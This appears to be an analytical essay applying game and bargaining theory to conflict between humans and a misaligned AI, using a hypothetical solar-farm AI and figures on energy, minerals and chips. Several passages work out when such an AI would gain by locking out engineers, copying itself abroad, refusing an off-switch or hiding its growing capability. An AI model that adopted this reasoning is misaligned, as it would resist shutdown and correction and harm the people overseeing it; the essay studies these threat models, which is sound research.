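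Something similar could happen at the power company. Suppose the engineers discover that the solar AI's goal differs from theirs. They would be content to leave it running until the next scheduled upgrade, and the AI would be content to wait because it expects to lose a fight. But the engineers realise that the AI may have read their messages and may lock them out before the upgrade, so they consider shutting it down tonight. The AI can work this out, which gives it a reason to lock them out this afternoon.

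Precautions can make such fears worse. In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for defence look the same as preparations for attack. An AI has few precautions as harmless as a fortress wall, which protects a city but cannot be used to invade another. Copying itself to servers abroad would protect it from a shutdown, but it would also do this if it were planning an attack. Similarly, humans may install a faster way to cut the power to a data centre and mean to use it only in an emergency, but the AI would then have less time to react if they decided to use it sooner.

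### How a small chance of hostility can spread

*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) surveys the formal theory of such conflicts and describes how fear can lead to a war that almost nobody wants. Each side chooses between attacking and holding back. Most possible opponents are "security-seekers", who prefer peace to war but might attack if they expected an attack. There is also a small chance that the opponent will attack whatever happens. Each side knows how much it would lose by attacking, but not how much the other would.

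Fear of meeting a committed attacker leads security-seekers to attack, starting with those who have the least to lose from fighting. This makes an attack more likely, so security-seekers with slightly more to lose attack too, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap. Under some assumptions, every possible opponent ends up attacking, even though all of them would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

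Suppose, for illustration, that each side is one of ten equally likely types and knows only its own type. Type 1 always attacks. Type 2 attacks if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 5%, type 3 if it is above 15%, and so on in steps of ten percentage points up to 85% for type 10. Type 1 alone makes the chance of an attack 10%, so type 2 attacks too. That raises the chance to 20%, so type 3 also attacks, and this continues until all ten types attack.

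The spread of attacks depends on how close together the types' thresholds are. If type 3 attacked only when the chance of being attacked was above 25%, instead of 15%, the process would stop after type 2. The chance of an attack would be 20%, and the other eight types could safely hold back. All ten would still attack if each side expected every type on the other side to attack, but a few committed attackers would no longer be enough to cause this.

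Baliga and Sjöström trace the trap to two conditions, an advantage in striking first and uncertainty on each side about the other's motives. In the expected-value test, the AI gains by striking first only if *p* is greater than *a*. If its copies could survive a human attack and fight back just as well afterwards, it could safely wait to see whether humans attacked. An AI that runs only on its developer's computers couldn't safely wait, since one surprise shutdown would destroy it, but it also has little chance of winning. The incentive to strike first is stronger for an AI that has just acquired some means of attack and could still lose them all in a day.

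Humans are more uncertain about an AI's motives than it is about theirs. Nobody can yet reliably read an AI's goals from its parameters, whereas an AI can read much of what people have written about their plans for it. People who don't suspect that an AI is misaligned have no reason to attack it out of fear. The fear becomes mutual only when they find out, or when they come to distrust AI systems in general.

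Committed attackers are also easy to imagine on both sides. A company that retires every model after a year will do so whatever the model intends, and in the example above, an AI with a 90% chance of winning would attack even if humans were entirely peaceful. But nobody knows how closely spaced the less committed types are, so the theory supports the claim that fear could spread between humans and an AI but doesn't show that it would.

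It is unclear how often fear of attack has led states to attack first. Writers often cite the First World War as an example. Baliga and Sjöström quote the strategist Fred Iklé, who thought each power mobilised in 1914 mainly because it feared that waiting would let the enemy strike a decisive first blow. They add that the historian Fritz Fischer instead blamed Germany's desire to expand its territory and commerce. If historians with access to the archives disagree about whether states acted from fear or aggression, an AI and a government would find it hard to tell during a crisis.

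Baliga and Sjöström note that when striking first matters, responding quickly to a strike can matter too, so each side watches for signs of an attack and has no time to clear up misunderstandings. A faulty warning system could lead a country to launch missiles at an enemy that had done nothing. To an AI, engineers taking servers offline for maintenance could look much like the start of a shutdown.

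### A game in which fear makes no difference

The best-known formal model of conflict between humans and AI gives fear a much smaller role. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that under present law, humans and misaligned AIs will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

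In the model, which covers moderately powerful AIs, an AI is legally its developer's property. It has no rights or duties, and its owner may copy, change or delete it. This situation is called the "state of nature" because the law does not protect the AI. A company loses money whenever a misaligned AI uses computers for its own purposes, so the company has a strong reason to replace it. If the AI resisted, the police and the courts would support the company.

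Each side either attacks or ignores the other. An attack is an attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. Humans could attack an AI by shutting it down, retraining it or taking total control of it. Salib and Goldstein assume that neither side would choose a limited attack, because the victim could regroup and retaliate. For example, an AI that killed only the chief executive who had tried to shut it down would then face a much larger group of people.

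The table gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' payoff second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

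In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gets its lowest payoff, zero, when it stays peaceful and the other attacks. This contradicts their claim that mutual conflict is "the worst possible result for everyone involved". Mutual attack does have the lowest combined payoff, 2000, compared with 5000 for a one-sided attack and 6000 for peace.

In this game, attacking is the AI's better choice whatever it believes about human intentions. If the chance of a human attack is *q*, the AI's expected payoff is 5000 − 4000*q* from attacking and 3000 − 3000*q* from ignoring humans. The difference, 2000 − 1000*q*, is always positive and is largest when *q* is zero, so the AI gains most from attacking when it is certain that humans are peaceful. Its main reason to attack is the prospect of taking over everything that humans would otherwise use, which makes this closer to the resource argument than to the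 threat argument.

The prisoner's dilemma also doesn't match Thomas Hobbes's state of nature. Baliga and Sjöström point out that Hobbes thought most people would prefer peace if they could be sure that others would stay peaceful. In his view, they fight because a few people are wicked and nobody can tell who they are. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would attack even if it were sure the other was peaceful.

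### Four assumptions about the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein say that the exact numbers don't matter as long as their order stays the same. They defend the order with four assumptions:

1. A successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used.
2. Attacks are costly, because they use up weapons, cause collateral damage and may provoke a counterattack.
3. It is better to attack than to be the one who has to defend.
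4. Mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

These four assumptions are reasonable, but they are not enough to produce a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a lone attacker gets 2500 instead of 5000 and the other payoffs stay the same. All four assumptions can still hold. Victory still brings extra resources, though the losses from fighting and the risk of defeat make an attack worth less than peace. An attacker still does better than a victim, and mutual attack still has the lowest total. But an AI that expects humans to be peaceful now prefers the 3000 it gets from peace to the 2500 it would get from attacking them. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers peace if it expects peace and prefers to attack if it expects an attack.

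In this game, whether the AI does better by attacking depends on *q*, the probability that humans attack. Attacking is worth 1000*q* + 2500(1 − *q*) to the AI, and ignoring humans is worth 3000(1 − *q*), so attacking is better only if *q* is above one third. Other payoffs can give a different threshold.

| Lone attacker's payoff | Attacking is better if the chance of a human attack is |
|---|---|
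| 5000 | anything, even zero |
| 3999 | anything, even zero |
| 2900 | above 9% |
| 2500 | above 33% |
| 2000 | above 50% |

The prisoner's dilemma therefore also requires that a lone attacker can expect more than it would get from peace. This condition is hard for a moderately powerful AI to meet. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the two sides' payoffs from peace total 6000. If a victor can take at most that amount and a failed attack is worth nothing, an expected payoff of 5000 requires at least an 83% chance of winning, or more if the fighting destroys anything. An AI with a 60% chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the total could expect 2880, less than it would get from peace. It would be in an assurance game and should attack only if it put the chance of a human attack above about 11%.

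A defender of the model could reply that payoffs measure how far each side achieves its goals, so adding them together may mean little. An AI might achieve far more than twice as much with the whole world as with half of it. Whether it would depends on what the AI wants, so a model that relies on this possibility needs assumptions about the AI's goals.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the state of nature could instead be an assurance game or a game of chicken, in which mutual attack is the worst outcome for both sides. If each side's payoff from mutual attack were -1000 instead of 1000, and the rest of their original table stayed the same, the AI should attack only if the chance of a human attack was below two thirds, so fear of attack would be a reason for restraint. This could describe the solar AI if its successor would produce almost as much electricity, because the AI would lose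 little by being replaced and a great deal in a war that wrecked the power grid.

They say they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies to many kinds of conflict and is the hardest of these games to escape. The second reason makes sense for their purpose, since they want to know whether giving AIs legal rights could bring peace, and a remedy that works in the hardest case should work in easier ones. But the difficulty of escaping a game is not evidence that humans and AIs will be in it. They also think their remedy would turn the conflict into an assurance game, where "uncertainty produces all the danger".

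The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the model's pessimistic result with examples from nature. It claims that power-seeking agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, and that there is no reason to expect humans and AI to be different. The examples do suggest that conflicting goals alone are not enough to cause all-out war. But the species that live together today are the ones that have not wiped each other out, so they make peaceful outcomes look more common than they are. Striking first is also most attractive when a single attack could eliminate all rivals, and few animals can do that.

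### Who are "humans" and "AIs"?

Salib and Goldstein treat all humans as one player, as theorists of war often do with countries. But their own account of shutdown gives a reason to treat AI companies separately. The company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets most of the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on anyone who might take the company's side, possibly all of humanity. A company could therefore find an attack worthwhile even if humanity as a whole would be better off leaving the AI alone.

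Treating humans as many players also changes the probabilities. Suppose ten companies and governments each have an independent 5% chance of attacking the AI. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In the first example, an AI with a 60% chance of winning would strike first if the chance of being attacked was above 29%, so it would strike here even though each of the ten was very likely to be peaceful. But an attack by one company does less damage than an attack by everybody. If a single attack would leave the AI with 0.5 instead of 0.1, the threshold rises to 67%, and the AI should wait because the 40% risk is below it.

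Striking first could also unite people who would otherwise act separately. Most of the ten might have no quarrel with the AI until it attacked, but then all of them would have a reason to help destroy it. So even if the AI feared only one of them, it would have to estimate its chance of winning against all ten.

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, replaces "humans" with particular organisations. It considers an AI facing the laboratory that built it, first while the AI depends on the laboratory's computers and staff, and then once it can survive without them. It also considers an AI working inside a country's national security system. The essay's payoffs are guesses, and the thresholds in the last column follow from them.

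| Human player | AI's payoff if both attack | If only the AI attacks | If only humans attack | If neither attacks | AI should attack if the chance of a human attack is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of humanity (Salib and Goldstein) | 1000 | 5000 | 0 | 3000 | anything, even zero |
| Laboratory, early | 200 | 1500 | 0 | 4000 | above 93% |
| Laboratory, later | 800 | 5000 | 0 | 4000 | anything, even zero |
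| State | 700 | 1800 | 200 | 3600 | above 78% |

While the AI still depends on the laboratory, destroying it would remove the AI's main source of support and might let a rival laboratory build a competing AI. Once the AI can manage alone, attacking is better for it whatever the laboratory does. The laboratory would still prefer peace with a peaceful AI (a payoff of 4000) to attacking one (2000). It attacks only because it can predict that the AI will attack. So fear alone can lead one side to attack, even when the other side attacks for gain.

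The state's game has two equilibria, mutual peace and mutual attack. *From Conflict to Coexistence* also calculates a mixed equilibrium, in which each side attacks with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between attacking and holding back. The state attacks 78% of the time and the AI 77%, and the essay concludes that the game is strongly biased towards conflict. But the figures favour peace, because the AI should attack only if it thinks the state is more than 78% likely to attack. If it had no idea what the state would do and put the chance at 50%, its expected payoff would be 1900 from holding back and only 1250 from attacking.

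The essay also questions the assumption that each side has just two choices, and adds a middle option for each. The AI can make itself hard to remove by becoming essential to the state, and the state can give the AI resources and a limited political voice while keeping safeguards. If both sides choose their middle option, each gets 4800, the most it can get. The essay calls this the only equilibrium in which neither side randomises, but under its payoffs mutual attack is another. If one side attacks, the other gets 500 whether it attacks back or takes the middle option, so neither gains by switching. The extra choices therefore make peace more attractive but don't rule out a war that both sides expect.

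The essay changes the human player several times, but each game it works out has only one. It proposes games with three and four players, including one with two states and two AIs, but gives no payoffs for them. So it does not settle how an AI should act when the laboratory prefers peace, the government is undecided and a foreign state wants the AI destroyed.

There may also be more than one AI. Salib and Goldstein think that the first AI to match human abilities could count as a single player even if it ran as millions of copies, as long as the copies had the same goals and could coordinate. They also suggest that this AI might discourage investment in other AIs. But they describe several companies racing to build such systems, and AIs from different companies could have different goals. An AI that fought humans while another stood aside might win but be too damaged to resist the other AI,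 which makes winning less valuable. The other AI is also a potential ally for the humans, which makes the AI fighting them less likely to win.

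## Why might humans and an AI fail to reach a peaceful bargain?

In the previous section's games, each side could only attack or hold back, but humans and an AI might also negotiate. Because fighting destroys things that both want, some division of those things should suit both better than a war. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, wrote that the central puzzle about war is that wars harm both sides and yet keep happening. He argued that an explanation of war has to show what prevents the two sides from reaching an agreement they would both prefer, as well as why a side might gain from attacking.

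This kind of agreement can be informal. For example, the solar AI might run the panels a little harder than the company would like, and the engineers might tolerate it because a fight for control would damage the farms.

### The range of possible bargains

Suppose A and B both want the same stock of resources, which counts as 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the war destroys a share *d*, and the winner takes what is left. On average a war gives A *p*(1 − *d*) and gives B (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Neither will accept less than that in peace, so both prefer a bargain to war if

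*p*(1 − *d*) < A's share < 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, both sides would accept a peaceful split that gives A anything from 0.4 to 0.6. If the solar AI were disputing a region's land with humans and had a 30% chance of winning such a war, both sides would prefer any split that gave it between 24% and 44% to fighting. The range is always *d* wide, so the more destructive a war would be, the wider the range of splits both sides would accept.

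Fearon assumed that neither side likes to gamble with everything it has, but an AI may like to. Suppose the AI values a share of the land at the square of its size, so half the land is worth a quarter as much to it as all of it. If each side has an even chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of the land, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405 to the AI. It would need 64% of the land in a peaceful deal to match that. Humans who value land in proportion to its size would expect 45% from war and so concede at most 55%, which leaves no bargain that both sides prefer to fighting.

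He also assumed that the sides can divide whatever they are disputing. The company and the solar AI, for example, can't each have their own model in full control of the same panels. Fearon argued that in such cases one side can usually pay the other, or they can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. But the loser of a lottery could still decide to fight. The political scientist Powell (2006) concluded that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one side can't trust the other to keep it.

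### Why an AI might be a difficult opponent

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applied Fearon's model to humans and AI. He argued that three causes of war would be unusually strong between them: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and a lack of shared limits on fighting. (His preprint gives the upper end of the bargaining range as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is B's value for war and would leave no range at all at even odds.)

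He restricted the argument to AIs that have goals conflicting with ours, can anticipate other agents' decisions, and are roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, he wrote, and models of strategy don't apply to much stronger ones, just as they don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills.

Fearon's theory identifies conditions under which war becomes possible, but it doesn't estimate how likely war is. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, when the conditions hold, whether war breaks out is a matter of chance, so the theory can't explain why a particular war happened.

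### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose again that war would destroy a fifth of the resources. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, so it demands at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. B puts A's chance at 0.4 and its own at 0.6, so it demands at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Together they demand 1.04, more than the total available. At this level of destruction, a bargain becomes impossible once the two estimates of A's chance differ by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of the resources, the demands could not exceed the total, however much the two sides disagreed about the odds.

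Goldstein expects the odds of winning a war between humans and an AI to be hard to estimate. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test is little help in predicting who would win, and there has never been such a war to learn from. Weapons that kill people may have no effect on software, and an AI's most effective methods might be ones that no army has used.

Goldstein acknowledges that this alone wouldn't make the two sides disagree, because they might be equally unsure. But he thinks they would analyse the evidence differently and that humans would tend to be overconfident. People who believe an AI can never be more than a docile tool will put their own chance of winning at 100% and see nothing to bargain about. Fearon would class much of this as limited rationality, because fully rational opponents with the same information should arrive at the same odds. So although this part of Goldstein's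 case may be the more realistic one, it doesn't support his stronger claim that war could break out even if both sides played their best strategies.

Opponents who disagree about their chances of winning often have reasons to hide their evidence from each other. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but according to Fearon it could not have corrected the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe its claims and explaining its plan would have helped them defeat it. An AI that had found a flaw in a power grid's software would be in the same position. If it described the flaw, engineers would repair it, and if it only claimed to have found one, they might suspect a bluff.

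Uncertainty about an opponent's strength can lead to war even when a side estimates the odds correctly. Suppose humans make the AI a single offer, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources and leave the rest to the winner. They think there is a 70% chance that the AI is weak and would win with probability 0.2, and a 30% chance that it is strong and would win with probability 0.6. A weak AI would accept a share of 0.16, but a strong one would fight if offered less than 0.48. Offering 0.48 guarantees peace and leaves humans 0.52. Offering 0.16 leaves them 0.84 if the AI is weak and an expected 0.32 from war if it is strong, for an average of 0.68. Humans therefore do better on average with the low offer, even though it carries a 30% risk of war.

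Humans couldn't find out how strong an AI is by asking it, because a weak AI would also claim to be strong if that brought a better offer. Fearon noted that states make their warnings believable by doing things a bluffing state would be reluctant to do, such as mobilising troops, but that these actions can also raise the risk of war. An AI could demonstrate its strength by blacking out a city for an hour, but this would also frighten people.

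*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) compared language models' signals with their actions in simulated nuclear crises, where the models played states. Over 21 games, Anthropic's model Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, 70% of the time it escalated further than it had signalled, so an opponent who had learned to trust it in small disputes would often have underestimated it in larger ones. Because the models were playing governments in a game, the results are weak evidence of how an AI would negotiate over its own future.

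### Shifts in power

A bargain can also fail when both sides agree about the odds of winning a war but expect them to change. Suppose the resources are available in each of three rounds, and whoever wins a war keeps the surviving 0.8 per round from then on. Humans would win with probability 0.6 in the first round. The AI then improves, which lowers their probability of winning to 0.2 in the second and third rounds.

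If humans fight at once, they can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 in each round, or 1.44 over three rounds. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most everything in the first round, which is worth 1. After that, it needs to concede only what they could get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 a round. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 1.32, so humans do better by attacking. This is a preventive attack, which one side makes now because it expects the other to be stronger later.

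| What happens | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Humans' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans attack in round 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.44 |
| Best peace for humans if the AI later uses its strength | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.32 |
| Equal shares, if the AI could be held to them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Best peace if humans' chance falls gradually, from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.64 |

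Both sides would do better with equal shares in every round than with war, since the AI can expect only 0.96 from fighting in the first round. But once the AI is stronger, it gains by demanding more, and humans know this in advance. As Fearon pointed out, the declining side fears the peace it will later have to accept, whether or not it also expects to be attacked.

The last row of the table shows that peace becomes possible again when humans lose the same amount of power in two steps rather than all at once, because they still have enough strength in the second round to insist on a reasonable share. Goldstein thinks AI is likely to produce sudden shifts in power because developers keep training models with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AI systems may speed up AI development.

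The AI can foresee a preventive attack and strike before it comes. If striking first raised its chance of winning in the first round from 40% to 50%, fighting would be worth 1.2 to it instead of 0.96, so an AI that was sure of an attack should strike. It would do better still by reaching the second round unharmed, because it could then take 0.84 a round, for a total of 1.68 even if it had conceded everything in the first. An AI that expects to grow stronger therefore has good reason both to be generous early on and to hide how fast it is improving.

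A particular model may be in decline, although Goldstein treats AI as the rising side. The solar AI doesn't get stronger while the company trains its replacement. Suppose it has an even chance of winning now and will have a 5% chance once the new model is running. Fighting now is worth 1.2 to it over the three rounds, while peace is worth at most 1.08, even if humans give it everything in the first round. So this AI has the preventive motive, even though AI as a whole is gaining on humans.

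Historians have found preventive motives in many wars. Fearon cites A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon thought their fear made them more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause one. A government worried about an AI's growth might similarly take risks it would otherwise avoid.

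An advantage in striking first creates another commitment problem. Suppose the solar AI would win 60% of the time if it locked the engineers out first, but only 30% of the time if they moved first, and that a fight would destroy a fifth of the output. Striking first would give the AI an expected 48% of the output, or the engineers 56%. Neither side would hold back for less, and the two shares again add up to more than the whole. Fearon doubted that this often causes war by itself, because the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons until July 1914. Humans and a powerful AI would have no such history to reassure them.

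### Why an off-switch is hard to bargain over

Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries went to war.

Goldstein argues that an off-switch would raise the same difficulty. Suppose that an AI and humans have even odds of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources, and that humans offer the AI half of everything if it lets them install a switch. The switch would raise humans' chance of winning to 90%. The AI's expected value from war would then fall from 0.4 to 0.08, and humans could cut its share to just above 0.08 without giving it a reason to fight. If the AI expects them to do this, it should refuse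 the switch, even though it would be content with half. Humans face the reverse problem when an AI asks for permission to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited improvement would shift some power to the AI.

That seems too pessimistic. Fearon noted that strategic territory leads to war only if the sides can't trade it in pieces small enough to keep each side's odds of winning roughly stable. Humans and an AI might be able to trade in small pieces too. For instance, the AI could accept an off switch for one data centre in exchange for access to another. Most developers also never have to bargain over an off switch, because they control the machines before the AI can object, but the problem does arise with an AI that is already strong enough to refuse.

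### Limits on a war

Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war would go more than why it would start. Even enemies often observe limits, such as not using poison gas. He models the choice as an assurance game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side observes the limits, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should observe the limits only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

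Schelling thought that enemies settle on limits through focal points, which are options that stand out to both sides without any discussion. Two people who are asked to name the same positive number, for example, tend to pick 1. In war, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point. Such limits work best when each side can answer a violation in kind, so a country may spare its enemy's cities for fear of losing its own.

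An AI might have no cities or civilians, and germs would not harm it. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, so humans could hardly attack the AI without endangering themselves. Goldstein concludes that humans would have little to offer an AI in return for sparing civilians, and that a war might escalate towards total war even if neither side wanted that.

But some limits on fighting would suit both sides, such as sparing a power grid that both rely on. Humans and an AI could also talk, and Fearon found it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate in an assurance game if coordination were their only problem. It is also uncertain whether war would be more likely without such limits. If both sides expect any war to become total, they expect it to be more destructive, so they would accept a wider range of bargains to avoid it.

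### Could an AI make promises that states cannot?

This section has so far treated the AI as no better at keeping its word than a government, but software might be able to do things that governments can't. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers how artificial general intelligences (AGIs) might deal with one another. One AGI could copy itself and let another inspect the copies until it was satisfied about what the first was committed to. If each had secrets that it couldn't safely reveal, copies of both could inspect one another and report only what was necessary for a deal. Two AGIs could also build a successor together whose goal was to carry out their treaty.

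An AI might change its own goals so that humans could trust its promises. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggested that this could help an AGI to cooperate, bargain and make promises. It would be an exception to Bostrom's claim that most agents have reason to keep their final goals unchanged. If the solar AI gave itself a lasting goal of leaving farmland alone, the engineers would have less to fear from its growth. But they would need to check that its goals had really changed, which they can't yet do reliably.

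Verification is harder between humans and an AI than between two AIs. The AI can't inspect copies of the engineers, and a company's promise not to retrain it may not survive a change of management. Clifton gives reasons to doubt that even AGIs would always be able to verify each other. They might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could redesign themselves to be transparent, or might fall dangerously behind a rival if they took the time to do so. Very complex systems might also be impossible to check fully.

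A promise can be useful without being completely believable. In the three-round example, suppose the AI offers equal shares throughout. Humans should accept only if they are more than 91% confident that it will keep its word after the first round. If it gives them everything in the first round and promises equal shares after that, 18% confidence is enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how the United States could reassure rival states if AI gave it a decisive advantage. Rivals who were already sure that the United States would overpower them would be hard to convince, but partial reassurance might be enough to keep uncertain rivals from starting a preventive war.

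A better ability to make commitments can also make conflict worse, because an AI could use it to bind itself to a threat as well as to a treaty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this ability "dual-use" because it can solve problems of trust but also create new risks.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in June 2026, DiGiovanni describes how bargaining between two AIs, Alice and Bob, could fail. They first choose their bargaining procedures and then make their demands. These procedures can be conditional. For example, Alice's might be to demand everything if she can prove that Bob's procedure would give in, and otherwise to accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. Each AI has to choose while still unsure what the other will commit to. If Alice commits to demanding 50% and Bob to demanding 70%, they may end up in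 a conflict that both would have preferred to avoid. DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither AI has private information, so bargaining in the model can fail even without the two main obstacles that Fearon identified. Clifton suggests that AIs could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance to bargain again whenever their demands are incompatible.

### Peace on bad terms

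Even a bargain that both sides keep could leave humans with very little. If an overwhelmingly powerful AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of the resources, it would accept any peace that left humans less than about 2%, and humans would accept any peace that left them more than about 1%. Both sides would therefore prefer peace to war if humans kept between about 1% and 2% of the resources and the AI took the rest.

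Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that people shouldn't expect bargaining to protect what they have now, because it guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. For humans, that could be much less than they had before the AI existed, since the AI could fight them or outcompete them for land and energy.

In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people will still leave them at least as well off as before if it needs them enough. Suppose people need 30% of all resources to be as well off as they were, and that this is also enough to keep them working for the AI. Without threats, both sides can then benefit only if the AI would lose more than 30% of its output without people. If it could manage entirely alone, people would have to be able to inflict losses on it of more than 30% of its output. Mohseni assumes, without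 proving it, that both the AI's need for people and their ability to inflict losses on it shrink as AI becomes more capable, but allows that an AI might go on needing people if new kinds of work for them kept appearing.

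## Would humans and an AI compete for the same resources?

Humans and an AI need to bargain over resources only if they want some of the same ones. According to premises 7 to 9 of the resource argument, an AI could always use more energy, matter or computing power, humans have some of what it could use, and the AI would gain more than it lost by taking it. Present-day figures and some arithmetic help test each claim.

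A conflict over resources can arise in three ways. People may be using something the AI wants, as when a field can either grow wheat or hold the solar AI's panels. People may control something they aren't using, such as a warehouse of spare panels that the AI can't install without the company's consent. Or the AI's growth may ruin something that people need and the AI doesn't want, such as a river poisoned by its panel factories.

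The field gives the AI a reason to push the farmers off their land. To get the spare panels, it needs only access to the warehouse, which it might ask for, buy or steal. The river gives it no reason to harm anyone, but people downstream could still die unless the AI's goals led it to keep the water clean.

### Electricity, minerals and computing power

Data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts (GW). The agency puts their share of the world's electricity demand at 1.5% in 2025 and projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, which would raise that share to about 3%.

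World electricity generation rose by more than 850 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). That increase was larger than the total consumption of data centres. An AI that wanted more electricity at this scale could get it from new power stations without taking it from households, although the stations might not be where it needed them. Current disputes over data-centre power, such as residents' objections to new sites and higher bills, are between humans.

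Better efficiency would not necessarily reduce an AI's demand for energy. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. More people were using AI, and newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. An AI with an open-ended goal could likewise use any energy it saved to do more.

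Minerals are a smaller part of the conflict so far. Data centres will need 512,000 tonnes of copper in 2030, according to IEA figures quoted in The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*. That is about 2% of world copper demand in 2024. The equivalent share is 2% for silicon, 3% for rare earths and 11% for gallium, a metal used in some chips.

Humans and an AI could both want copper, which is also needed for homes and vehicles. BEST Magazine, a battery trade publication, reports an IEA projection that announced mines will supply 30% less copper than the world demands in 2035. The problem with gallium is more about who controls it, since China does 95% of the refining, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Metals, unlike fuel, can be reused, so an AI could also recycle old cables and machines.

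Human bodies would be a poor source of materials. Eight billion people weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, and most of their weight is water. Yudkowsky's point that an AI could use people's atoms for something else is equally true of the rock beneath them.

Computing power differs from energy and minerals because nobody needs AI chips to stay alive. In January 2026 the world's AI chips had as much computing power as 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor, and needed over 10 GW to run, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also estimates that Google alone had about a quarter. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they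 use, according to Epoch AI.

An AI with money could rent chips too, unless the owners refused. It might instead try to seize them, but the gain would be limited. If it already ran on a quarter of the world's AI chips and took all the others, its computing power would quadruple. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate it would quadruple in about 15 months without a war. The AI would also have to keep the chip factories running, which for now takes human workers.

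### How far would an AI have to grow?

The world's total energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts (TW), nearly 350 times the power that data centres used. The table shows how many times data centres' power use would have to double to reach this and some larger amounts.

| Amount of power | TW | Doublings from 2025 | Years at one doubling every five years | Years at one doubling a year |
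|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2025 | 0.055 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All human energy use | 19 | 8.4 | 42 | 8 |
| Waste heat that would warm the Earth about as much as doubled carbon dioxide | 2,000 | 15.1 | 76 | 15 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 174,000 | 21.6 | 108 | 22 |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion | 52.6 | 263 | 53 |

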